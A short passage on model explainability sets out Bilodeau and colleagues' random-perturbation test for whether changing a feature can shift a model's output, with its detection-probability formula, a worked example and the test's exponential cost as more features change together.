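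If users can state their question exactly, they may not need an attribution at all. Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. The user tries n random values in that range and looks for a large enough change. If the output can't change by more than L per unit of the feature, this test never gives a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect is

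1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries give a 92 per cent chance. Unfamiliar inputs aren't a problem here, because the user is asking what the model does on those inputs.

The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. Checking ten pixels for a watermark with a detection rate above 90 per cent takes about 20,000 runs, so this approach can't cover a whole photograph. Methods such as RISE also run the model on many altered inputs and are more efficient, but Bilodeau and colleagues point out that nobody has established which questions researchers can reliably answer with them.
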